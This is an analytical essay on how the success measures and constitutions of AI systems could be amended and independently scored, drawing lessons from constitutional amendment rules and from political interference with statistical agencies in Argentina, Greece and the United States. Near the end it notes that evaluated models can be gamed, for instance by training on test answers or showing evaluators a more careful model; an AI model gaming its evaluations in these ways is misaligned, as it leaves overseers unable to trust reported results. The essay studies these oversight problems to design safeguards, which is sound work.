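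In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI was verified sooner. The companies have rewritten their terms several times, so these may no longer be in force.

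A panel can stop one side from declaring on its own that it has met the definition. But "most economically valuable work" can be interpreted in many ways, so the panel could end up choosing a definition while appearing only to check one. The fixed dates limited how much depended on that choice.

### What each protection costs

A formula like Argentina's gives the strongest protection to people who were already promised payments. It protects them from both honest and dishonest revisions, and it leaves the statistical office free to improve its main series. But both sides remain tied to an old measure that may become less accurate every year, and someone has to keep producing it.

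The veto in section 21 took less work to operate, since nobody had to maintain a second index. But it protected a small group of bondholders by keeping a faulty index in use for everyone else for another eleven years. People with RPI-linked pensions benefited from the delay only by accident. Because the veto had an end date, the Authority had a reason to wait for it to expire instead of negotiating with the people who would lose from the change.

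An outside verifier is most useful when a result needs judgement rather than a formula. But verification doesn't prevent anyone from rewriting the definition beforehand, and it depends on who appoints the experts and how much they are allowed to see.

A formula would be the best choice for most AI success measures, and it could be much simpler than Argentina's. The multiplication and division in the Argentine clause have the same effect as an instruction to use the old series. If the hypothetical hospital pays its vendor by the four-hour score, their contract can name the version of the score that counts, require the hospital to keep recording ambulance arrivals, and specify who will calculate the result.

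## What do constitutional amendment rules suggest?

A contract can fix which version of a measure applies to the people who sign it, but somebody still has to decide when the measure should change for everyone else. Constitutions raise a similar problem. It must be possible to correct their mistakes and adapt them to new circumstances, without letting whoever is in power rewrite the limits on that power. Countries have tried several kinds of amendment rules, each suited to preventing a different abuse.

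### Devices and the abuses they prevent

A supermajority requirement stops a party with a narrow and perhaps temporary lead from rewriting the constitution alone. In Hungary, for example, two-thirds of all members of parliament must approve an amendment. The protection weakens when the electoral system gives the winner extra seats. In 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote but 68% of the seats, and in 2011 they adopted a new constitution without needing other parties' votes.

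Requiring approval from separate bodies stops a single institution from enlarging its own powers. Two-thirds of each house of the US Congress can propose an amendment, but three-quarters of the states must ratify it. Small minorities can therefore block changes that most people want. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports Justice Antonin Scalia's calculation that less than 2% of the population could stop an amendment, and his view that amending the Constitution "ought to be hard, but not that hard."

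Some constitutions require two legislative votes on an amendment, with an election between them, so that voters can remove legislators who support a self-serving change. Until January 2025, an amendment in El Salvador needed a simple majority in one legislature and two-thirds in the next, according to Dinero's *Amendments to the Constitution approved in a single legislative period*.

Delaying a change deters people from making it for their own profit. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. Members can still vote for a raise, but they can't be sure of receiving it. The deterrent is fairly weak, because most members who run for re-election win.

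A very large majority can satisfy all these rules. In March 1933, after the government had arrested or shut out the Communist deputies, the German parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Article 79(3) of Germany's current constitution, the Basic Law, therefore forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the country's division into states. In *America's Amoral Constitution*, the legal scholar Richard Albert contrasts this kind of clause with the US Constitution, where "no rule is unamendable".

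An unamendable clause needs someone to enforce it, usually a court. India's constitution has no such clause, but in 1973 its Supreme Court ruled, by seven judges to six, that Parliament may not use amendments to destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Two years later, a lower court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election because she had broken electoral law. Parliament responded by retroactively rewriting the electoral law and amending the constitution to bar courts from reviewing her election. The Supreme Court struck down the part of the amendment that protected her election. But it applied the rewritten electoral law, including the changed definition that decided the case, so she kept her seat.

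Judges can also use this power to protect themselves. In 2015 the same court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians a say in choosing judges.

### Attacks on the amendment rule itself

In 2013 the legal scholar David Landau coined the term "abusive constitutionalism" for amending or replacing a constitution to make a country significantly less democratic. This is hard to stop because every step may be legal. Hungary's old constitution, for instance, required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new one. But two-thirds could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz did so in 2010.

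El Salvador's constitution required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, and legislators used that procedure to remove the requirement. According to ConstitutionNet's *From Term Limits to No Limits*, the outgoing legislature voted on 29 April 2024 to let a single legislature amend the constitution, and the new legislature ratified the change on 29 January 2025. Voters had elected the new legislature in February 2024, before the first vote, so they had no chance to consider the proposal when choosing who would decide on it.

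Supporters presented the reform as an extra safeguard. A legislature would need three-quarters of the votes to ratify its own amendment, instead of two-thirds, and one deputy called this "one more lock", as quoted in El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024). But President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of the 60 seats, so they could easily meet the higher threshold. Waiting for another election would have been an obstacle. On 31 July 2025 they approved and ratified changes that allow indefinite presidential re-election and extend terms to six years. The vote was 57 to 3, according to the Associated Press' *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025).

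El Salvador's constitution also had an unamendable clause on alternation in the presidency, which the 2024 reform left in place. The clause made no difference because in 2021 the governing party had dismissed and replaced the judges who could have enforced it. The country had a supermajority rule, a second vote, an unamendable clause and a constitutional court, but they all failed because one party controlled every body that could have blocked the change.

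### How large should the majority be?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock propose a way to choose a voting threshold. Suppose $k$ members of a group must agree before it can act. Let $E(k)$ be the cost that members expect to bear from decisions they oppose, and let $D(k)$ be the cost of reaching a decision, including time spent bargaining. $E$ falls as $k$ rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when everyone has a veto. $D$ rises, and rises steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold minimises

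$$E(k) + D(k).$$

Suppose the invented hospital has a committee of ten that can change its success measure. If $E(k) = 1.5(10-k)^2$ and $D(k) = k^2$, their sum is lowest when six members must agree. A change of aim could hurt the outvoted members much more than a change of method. If that raises $E(k)$ to $4(10-k)^2$, the best threshold is eight. But if the present measure is doing harm while the committee argues, $D(k)$ rises too. Doubling $D(k)$ lowers the best threshold for the change of aim from eight to seven.

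These numbers are arbitrary, but the model gives a good reason to require more agreement on aims than on methods. But it assumes that everyone harmed by a decision has a vote, which is an important gap when applying it to AI. A unanimity rule would protect ten managers from one another, yet they could still all agree to stop counting the time patients spend in ambulances, and the patients would have no protection.

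### Could a voting rule survive its own vote?

Buchanan and Tullock also ask how a group should choose the rule by which it chooses rules, but they don't say much about whether the group would keep it. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, take up that question. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative could win a vote held under the existing rule. If a change needs $s$ votes, let $U_i(s)$ be the probability that member $i$ gets the result they want. The rule is self-stable if, for every other threshold $s'$,

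$$\#\{i : U_i(s') > U_i(s)\} < s.$$

In words, fewer than $s$ members prefer any particular alternative.

One of their examples fits the hospital committee. Suppose six members are managers, each with a 99% chance of supporting any given change to the measure, and the other four are doctors, each with a 1% chance. Nobody knows yet what the next proposal will be, so members choose the threshold most likely to put them on the winning side.

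If exactly four people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all managers, so any particular manager has about a two-in-three chance of being one of them and wanting the proposal to pass. If only three people support it, that chance is just under half, so managers prefer a threshold of four. By similar reasoning, doctors prefer a threshold of eight.

| Threshold in force | Who would change it | Votes for the change | Result |
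|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Everyone, to raise it to 4 | 10 | It changes |
| 4 | Doctors, to raise it | 4 | It changes |
| 5 or 6 | Managers, to lower it to 4 | 6 | It changes |
| 7 | Managers to lower it, doctors to raise it | 6 or 4 | It stays |
| 8 | Managers, to lower it | 6 | It stays |
| 9 or 10 | Everyone, to lower it to 8 | 10 | It changes |

Only thresholds of seven and eight votes are self-stable. If the committee starts with a simple majority of six and nobody looks ahead, the managers will lower the threshold to four. The four doctors will then have enough votes to raise it to eight, where it will stay.

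Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters in which any threshold would lose a vote to another. A separate rule for changing the threshold can solve this. In their model, a group that uses a simple majority for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change the voting rule is always stable. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough, because in a group of sixteen, eleven people who want a lower threshold can outvote the five who don't.

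A supermajority rule is weak if a simple majority can repeal it. California once required local school bonds to win two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority in a statewide ballot could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote, which was less than the new threshold.

These results assume that every vote counts equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, also allows rules that give some people more weight, and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Dictatorship is the only rule that is sure to survive if each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal and indifferent voters may vote either way. This result depends on pessimistic assumptions about ties and on voters who don't look ahead, so it shows a risk but doesn't predict what will happen. Gafni also doubts that a separate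 amendment rule offers much protection, because people who control budgets, appointments and emergency decisions can make it ineffective. El Salvador's governing party did something close to this when it replaced the judges.

### Do difficult rules reduce amendment?

In 1994 the political scientist Donald Lutz built an index of amendment difficulty by scoring each step in a procedure and adding the scores. Comparing American states and a sample of countries, Lutz found that constitutions with higher scores changed less often, while longer constitutions changed more often.

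Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, reply that the formal rule predicts amendment less well than a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. Germany and Japan make this plausible. One ranking discussed in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* rates their constitutions equally hard to amend, and among the hardest in the world. But Germany has amended its Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan went more than seventy-five years without amending its 1947 constitution.

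Culture is hard to measure, though. Ginsburg and Melton measure it by the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution. By this measure the United States has a very rigid culture, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, which preceded its present constitution. Balkinization (2020) describes Albert's criticism of this measure. Countries also often keep their amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the earlier rate may partly reflect the rule rather than people's attitudes. Ginsburg and Melton's results are good evidence that a written procedure doesn't determine how often people use it, but weaker evidence that culture does.

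Rigid constitutions do not reliably last longer. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, Albert puts the average lifespan of a constitution at nineteen years worldwide and forty-three in democracies. These figures come from work by Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, who also found that constitutions generally last longer if they are easier to amend. People who can't amend a constitution may replace it. John Locke wrote one for Carolina in 1669 that nobody was supposed to change, and it did not last. But countries differ in many other ways, and the US Constitution is unusually old even though it is hard to amend.

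The US Constitution has also changed without amendment. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many scholars think fundamental new rules can take hold this way, for instance through court decisions. AI developers can get around a rigid document even more easily, by changing reward signals and system prompts instead. An amendment rule would therefore have to cover any change large enough to alter what the system is rewarded for in training.

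### Which parts of an AI measure should be hard to change?

*Open problems with Claude’s constitution* argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because the company is answering very difficult questions for almost the first time and circumstances are changing quickly. The history of proxy measures supports this. If a hospital had entrenched medical cost as its way of identifying sick patients, researchers could have shown that the measure was wrong and still been unable to replace it.

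The case for entrenchment is stronger for the procedure than for the measure. A developer could make it hard to repeal the amendment rule itself and the duties to publish every change and to keep reporting results under the old definition. These duties would remain useful if the measure turned out to be wrong, and would help people discover the mistake. The developer could also entrench a few protections against itself, such as a ban on training a model to help its owners seize power. At the hospital, the managers should be able to replace the four-hour limit fairly easily, but not the requirement to record when ambulances arrive.

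OpenAI's root rules may look entrenched, but the company can amend them by the same process as a guideline about swearing.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), similarly separates methods from aims. A technical body could change specific definitions and methods, subject to a veto by the treaty's executive council. Changes to the treaty's purposes or governance would require a formal amendment. This arrangement is sensible, but the technical body could still change an aim by redefining a term, so the veto matters even for changes that look technical.

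*Living constitutions* also proposes a relatively fixed core, based on human rights and democratic values, with other provisions open to revision. Where disagreement persists, the document would record the minority's wording beside the majority's, so readers could see whether the same group kept losing.

The paper tests a simplified version in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of fifty, half of whose members are developers. Some citizens are hostile, meaning that they try to insert harmful rules. When up to 55% of citizens were hostile, no more than a tenth of the adopted rules were harmful in at least 95% of runs. But the simulation assumes that all the developers are honest. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, almost every adopted rule in the typical run was harmful. The results are therefore weak evidence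 about whether the process would restrain a developer that wanted to abuse it. Self-interested developers with the same number of seats would have as much power as the honest ones in the simulation.

### Who would be the second approving body?

A second body can prevent abuse only if the first can't control it. Departments inside one company don't meet that condition, since they report to the same chief executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more promising candidate because it already elects most of the board, but the company would have to give it a direct vote on amendments.

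In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), the political economist Andy Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, an enlightened king whose successors were free to abandon his values, because the company writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution and can rewrite it at will. As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal discussions. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Hall also wants amendments to the constitution to go through a process that Anthropic doesn't control alone.

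Letting employees trigger a review is a good idea, because they may see a problem before any outsider. But the proposed board could only delay a model, not reject a new definition of success. A company willing to wait 90 days could still adopt any definition it liked.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a public council that would write AI constitutions. Developers would have to use these constitutions in models they sold to the US government. The council would have more leverage than an advisory board, but developers could offer other customers models trained to a different standard.

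A government agency could also approve amendments, but in the United States that might violate the right to free speech. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that the First Amendment protects the parts of AI constitutions that express a company's values. They think the government could probably require developers to publish their constitutions and could refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications. A power to veto changes to a company's stated values would be much harder to defend in court.

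### What would delay cost?

Delay gives people time to find a disguised abuse, but it also prolongs the harm done by a bad measure. Suppose the four-hour score causes two patients a day to wait dangerously long, and an honest revision would prevent this. One proposal in ten is really an attempt to flatter the managers, and would harm 1,000 patients before anyone reversed it. If a delay always exposes such proposals, a delay of $d$ days is worth its cost when

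$$0.1 \times 1000 > 0.9 \times 2 \times d,$$

which means when $d$ is less than about 56 days. On these figures the hospital should accept a delay of 30 days but not one of 90. If the present measure harmed ten patients a day, even 12 days would be too long.

An approving body can also cause delays without intending to. The committee in the *Living constitutions* simulation could review twenty items per round. Even with no hostile citizens, it had an average backlog of 465 items after a hundred rounds.

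If a recent change caused this harm, letting the developer immediately restore an earlier version would avoid much of it. That wouldn't help if the measure had been wrong from the start, as with the health software that predicted cost. Then the developer could adopt an urgent change that expired after 30 days unless the second body approved it. Gafni's warning about emergency powers applies here, because a developer that could keep renewing a temporary definition would never need approval. The rule would have to forbid renewal on substantially the same terms.

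A delay like the one on congressional pay could apply to people who would profit from a revision. If the hospital's managers wanted to start timing at the nurse's assessment, the new score could guide doctors immediately but count towards the managers' reviews only from the following year. Patients would not have to wait for any improvement, and the managers could not use the revision to protect this year's bonuses.

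### What an author of Claude's constitution says about amendment

Joe Carlsmith emphasized public disclosure in a talk on AI constitutions at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). He wants developers to publish the constitution of any model in significant use, including use inside the company, and to publish changes soon after making them. He also wants the constitution to forbid the company itself from misusing the model. If Anthropic then replaced the text with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive says, the public would see the change and could object.

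Carlsmith acknowledges that a company might hide a change, or that people might object without any effect. Carlsmith called Anthropic's process for making decisions about the document "pretty informal", with an organisation chart and "final deciders", and said the company may need something more formal as these decisions become more consequential.

*Open problems with Claude's constitution* suggests that Anthropic make a modest commitment for now to always consult Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. The essay also argues that Anthropic would struggle to hide an amendment from future models, because their training data will include so much discussion of the old text. Neither safeguard would stop the company from amending the constitution.

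Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways a model can relate to its constitution. A model could treat the document as law and constantly check what it requires, so if the text were amended, the model's behaviour should change too. Alternatively, developers can use the document to shape a model's character, so that the model values honesty directly instead of checking whether the constitution demands it. Carlsmith compares this to someone who keeps the values their parents raised them with even if the parents change their minds. Anthropic trains Claude mainly in this second way.

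Treating the document as law would make mistakes quicker to correct, but it would also give whoever controls the text immediate control over the model. Carlsmith worries about a character that would commit atrocities if someone rewrote the document to demand them. If developers instead use the text to shape character, a new version has little effect until they train a model on it. That gives people some time to object, but it also delays urgent corrections.

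### No electorate and no court

The comparison with national constitutions is weakest where the safeguards depend on voters or judges. El Salvador's old rule could have worked because an election between the two votes might have produced a legislature with different members and interests. If Anthropic's staff voted twice, six months apart, nobody outside the company would have chosen any of the voters. A two-thirds vote of employees would have a similar weakness, since managers hire and fire them.

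Users can stop using a model, which is a little like voting. Carlsmith thinks competition between different AI constitutions is valuable but points out that only three or four companies lead the field. Leaving also doesn't let users accept one amendment and reject another, and people affected by someone else's use of a model can't leave.

McMullan and Frazier note that no independent judge settles disputes about what an AI constitution means. Carlsmith thinks something like a court may eventually be needed, and that AI systems could help it consider far more cases than human judges can. At present, Claude interprets the text when it helps generate training data, and Anthropic decides how to use the results. An unamendable clause in Claude's constitution would therefore be a promise Anthropic made to itself. The company could delete the clause, interpret it narrowly or train a specialised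 model that the document doesn't cover.

A developer could make its promise more binding by putting the amendment procedure into a contract. Hall, writing in Free Systems, suggests that an independent trust or an insurer with audit rights could enforce the contract, as long as the developer could not dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone. An ordinary court could then order the developer to follow the procedure without deciding what values the model should have. The developer would still have to agree to the contract, unless a law or a large customer required it.

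## What does the independence of statistical agencies suggest?

A developer that followed a strict amendment procedure could still calculate its own score. Governments have a similar conflict of interest, because voters judge them partly by official figures for jobs and prices. Many countries therefore give their statistical agency professional independence, meaning it can choose methods and publish results without political direction. Politicians have sometimes overridden this independence. Even when they don't, statisticians who improve a formula can move billions of dollars from one group to another.

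### Concept, method and figure

An official statistic depends on three decisions: which concept to measure, such as unemployment; which method to use, such as which households to interview and what to ask them; and what figure to publish and when. A new concept is an aim change and a new method is a method change, but an official who alters the figure misreports the result without changing the aim or the method.

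Countries divide these decisions differently:

| Decision | US consumer prices | Greek government deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) decides what its index measures, and Congress decides which payments follow the index | European Union law defines the deficit |
| Method | BLS | The head of the Greek statistics authority, within European accounting rules |
| Figure | BLS | The head of the authority, with checks by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office |

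The Greek arrangement separates concept from method more cleanly because no Greek official can redefine the deficit. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has considerable influence over the concept, but Congress can switch to another index if it dislikes the effects. In 2017, for instance, Congress tied income tax brackets to a slower-growing price index and left Social Security pensions on the old one.

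### What each protection prevents

The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994, say that agencies should choose methods on strictly professional grounds and explain them to the public. Ministers therefore can't use the excuse that choosing a method is ordinary politics. No court enforces the principles, so they mainly give statisticians a standard to appeal to.

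A fixed term stops each new government from installing its own chief statistician, but it doesn't stop a government from firing one over an unwelcome statistic unless the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. Canada's chief statistician has had both protections since 2017. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can end it early without giving a reason.

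Release calendars stop officials from choosing a convenient day to publish statistics. If an agency has announced that it will publish unemployment figures on a certain Friday, a minister can't delay bad figures until after an election without the public noticing.

Limits on early access stop insiders from trading on a figure or preparing excuses for it. The US president's economic advisers receive the jobs report the day before publication. About an hour before a strong report came out in June 2018, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to the numbers, and bond prices moved at once. Britain's Office for National Statistics ended ministers' early access to its figures in 2017.

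Advance notice of a new method stops an agency from choosing whichever method gives the best result. Oklahoma's education department gave no such notice when it lowered its pass marks after students had taken the tests.

A published revision policy prevents selective correction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment from a monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. Some respond late, so the bureau revises each estimate twice on a known schedule. Without a schedule, it could correct only the errors that embarrassed the government.

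Publishing the old and new series side by side keeps readers from mistaking a change in method for a change in the world. It is the only one of these protections that still helps readers after a bad revision takes effect.

### Argentina's price index

In early 2007 Guillermo Moreno, Argentina's secretary for domestic trade, took control of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics office. His job was to hold prices down, so the index measured his own success. He had already pressed the index's director, Graciela Bevacqua, for the confidential list of shops where INDEC collected prices.

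El Cronista describes how Moreno forced out Bevacqua and most of the career staff. For the next seven years, official inflation stayed close to 10% a year. Using prices from supermarket websites, the economist Alberto Cavallo estimated that actual inflation between 2007 and 2011 was more than twice the official rate. The low figures also reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked bonds.

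Moreno's department fined private economists who published higher estimates. El Cronista reports that appeal courts later cancelled the fines, including one on Bevacqua's consultancy. The fines show how much a false figure depends on no one publishing a competing estimate.

A court convicted Moreno of abuse of authority and destroying public records in August 2024, and gave him a suspended three-year sentence and a six-year ban from public office, according to MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024). An appeal court upheld the sentence in May 2025, leaving the Supreme Court as his only remaining appeal, as Cholila Online (2025) reports. By then 18 years had passed, and a punishment that distant will hardly deter a politician who needs good figures before the next election.

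In 2026 a different Argentine government interfered by keeping an old method in place. According to MercoPress (2026), INDEC had prepared an index based on what households bought in 2017 and 2018 to replace one that used a 2004 basket. The new method had been ready for over a year, and INDEC had announced the 10 February release date months ahead, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, then postponed the new index until inflation had come down for good, without setting a date.

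Caputo said that changing the inflation formula at that point might have led people to suspect manipulation, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*. But the article also mentions estimates that the new formula could show higher inflation, and few people would suspect a government of rigging figures to make itself look worse.

INDEC still published January's inflation figure on the promised day, reporting 2.9% for the month under the old method (Debre, 2026). The release calendar had protected the figure but not the method. Caputo could decide when the statisticians were allowed to improve their method, so he didn't need to alter a number. Similarly, a party with an interest in an AI system's results can benefit as much from blocking a revision to its success measure as from making one.

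### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a former statistician at the International Monetary Fund, became head of Greece's new statistics authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he sent Eurostat a revised figure for the 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% that Greece had reported in April. The Economist's *Significant figure* reports that Eurostat verified his numbers and his method. But Greece was in a debt crisis, and politicians in two rival parties blamed the figure for the austerity that the country's lenders demanded.

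Prosecutors accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit, a charge that could have put him in prison for life. Judges cleared him of it for the third time in 2019. Prosecutors also accused him of breaching his duty, because he had not asked ELSTAT's board to approve the figures before he sent them to Eurostat.

The second charge concerned who decides what figure to publish. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, points out that the European Statistics Code of Practice gives this responsibility to the head of the office alone. Xafa strongly supports Georgiou, but the rule makes sense regardless, because if a board could vote on the deficit figure, its members could bargain over the result of a calculation.

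A court acquitted Georgiou of the breach in 2016. Another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, and the Greek Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court annulled the conviction. It held that the 2017 court had misinterpreted the law, according to *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* (2026), a column in the newspaper *Ta Nea*.

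Georgiou also lost a case for "simple slander", a Greek offence that can cover true statements if they damage someone's reputation. Amstat News (2023) reports that the Supreme Court annulled a ruling against him in that case in May 2023.

Georgiou's independence held in the sense that Greece still uses his method. But he spent about 15 years under investigation or in court for using it, and any later chief statistician would have known the risk of doing the same. Rules that protect the office are not enough if prosecutors can pursue the person who holds or held it. Whoever computes an AI system's score would likewise need personal protection from lawsuits by a company whose system scored badly.

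### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said the numbers were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He offered no evidence. The revisions were unusually large, but they came on the bureau's normal schedule.

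Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who now leads the bureau, by 51 votes to 47. He is an inflation specialist who joined the bureau in 2015 and was working at the White House when Trump chose him.

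Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data. The bureau kept publishing bad news, including several months of job losses. On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation, it cut its estimates for May and June 2026, in the largest revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

A shortage of money caused the changes in methods and coverage that Mutikani describes. In 2025 the bureau collected fewer prices for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown also prevented it from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, so it failed to publish the rate for the first time. Manning and Mance report that response rates to the jobs survey have fallen, and staff are still looking for ways to improve the survey.

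Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau will announce each change beforehand along with the research behind it. This is a good rule, but it depends on the promise of an official whom the president can dismiss at any time. The career staff are also in a weak position. More than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and the administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees into a category with less job protection. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that statisticians will be among them.

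In Argentina the figures became unreliable after Moreno removed the people who calculated them. In the United States the president removed only the head of the agency, and so far the figures appear to have stayed reliable. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a large permanent staff protects a statistic better than an independent-minded director does.

### The Boskin Commission

Independence keeps out people who want a particular answer, but it doesn't make the choice of method neutral, as an argument over the American consumer price index in the 1990s shows. The Senate Finance Committee had appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to examine the index. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the index would overstate the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range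 of 0.8 to 1.6 points.

The index tracked the price of a fixed basket of goods. If beef became expensive and people bought chicken instead, the basket still contained beef. The index was also slow to reflect discount shops, better products and new ones.

An error of 1.1 points sounds small, but it compounds. After twelve years, a pension that rose with the index would be too high by roughly

$$1.011^{12} - 1 \approx 14\%.$$

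Slightly under a third of federal spending, most of it on pensions, was tied directly to consumer prices, and so were income tax brackets. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bias would add $148 billion to the 2006 deficit and $691 billion to the national debt by that year. If the effect is roughly proportional to the bias, the commission's plausible range for the bias implies about $500 billion to about $1 trillion of extra debt.

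Correcting the index would therefore take a great deal of money from pensioners and taxpayers, and spare younger people from paying it back later. It would also affect private contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *CPI Change Would Affect Everyone* explained that many union agreements tied wages to the index, so those workers could expect smaller pay rises.

An earlier correction had already shown how much can depend on a technical choice. Until 1983 the BLS measured homeowners' costs mainly by house prices and mortgage rates. That year it switched its main index to the cost of renting a similar home, and in 1985 it did the same for the index used to set Social Security pensions. It did not revise the official figures for earlier years, but it produced an experimental series that applied the new method back to 1967. By comparing the two, Treasury economists calculated that the old treatment of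 housing had added $271 billion to the national debt by 1996 through Social Security alone. Because the official figures were not revised, pensioners kept increases that the new method would not have given them. This was arguably fair to people who had planned around their pensions, but it meant that statisticians had decided a question of fairness.

Economists also disagreed about the size of the remaining bias. According to The New York Review of Books, some thought the BLS already adjusted too much for quality improvements, perhaps by as much as the commission thought it adjusted too little. An independent expert would have had to choose between these views, and either choice would have moved hundreds of billions of dollars.

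The commission recommended that the BLS make the cost of living its objective, instead of the price of a fixed basket. In this report's terms, that is a change of aim, although technical experts proposed it. The commission left Congress and the president to decide whether to reduce benefits.

An earlier proposal to trim the annual increase in benefits by half a point had won only 46 votes in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress*. But the BLS could improve how it measured inflation without a vote. In testimony for the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, Lorenzen estimates that the bureau's later changes lowered measured inflation by about 0.35 points a year. These changes fed into benefits and taxes automatically, "with little notice or controversy". The statisticians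 made about 70% of the reduction that the Senate had declined to make. They were right to correct errors they knew about, but pensioners who objected could not vote them out.

### Who should compute an AI system's score?

Moreno and Trump both had power over the people who calculated a figure by which others judged them. AI developers usually have more power because they do the calculation themselves, as OpenAI does when it tests its models against the Model Spec.

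An outside body could take over those tests. It would announce its publication dates and any change of method in advance, and would score each new model against both the old and the new version of the document. OpenAI would still decide what the document says, at least until someone else gained a say, but it would no longer score its own models. At the invented hospital, a regional statistics office could calculate the four-hour score from the original arrival and treatment times. The managers would then have to argue openly for starting the clock at the nurse's assessment.

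Such a body would need money that doesn't depend on its results. If developers chose and paid their own scorer, they could take their business to a more lenient one. A compulsory levy on all large developers, fixed for several years at a time, would largely prevent this. A hostile legislature could still cut the levy, and the BLS's experience suggests that slow underfunding can damage the figures more than a public attack does.

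Access to data is a harder problem. Statistical agencies can often compel people to answer, and they promise confidentiality in return. An AI scorer without legal powers would have to rely on what developers chose to provide. A developer could submit a more careful version of the model than the one its customers use, or provide a flattering selection of conversations. The scorer would need to test the deployed model with its real system prompts and draw its own sample of conversations, under strict privacy rules. Voluntary cooperation seems a poor substitute for legal powers, since federal law doesn't oblige most American employers to answer the jobs survey and fewer of them now answer it.

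The scorer would also have to keep its test questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train models on the answers. Price statisticians handle a similar risk by publishing their methods but not the list of shops, which is why Moreno's demand for the list was so alarming. An AI scorer could likewise explain how it writes and marks questions, and release the questions once it stopped using them.

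Developers will object that they understand their models better than any public office could. That knowledge matters more for designing a test than for running one, and developers could help with the design without controlling the result. The Boskin Commission wanted the BLS to have a permanent way of getting outside expertise of this kind. Recruiting experts would still be difficult, because AI companies pay far more than governments do, and experts on loan from a company might own shares in it. AI tests also go out of date much faster than price indexes. Six months' notice of a new method is reasonable for inflation, but an AI test could be obsolete by then, so an office that scores AI systems would have to give shorter notice and rely more on publishing old and new scores together.

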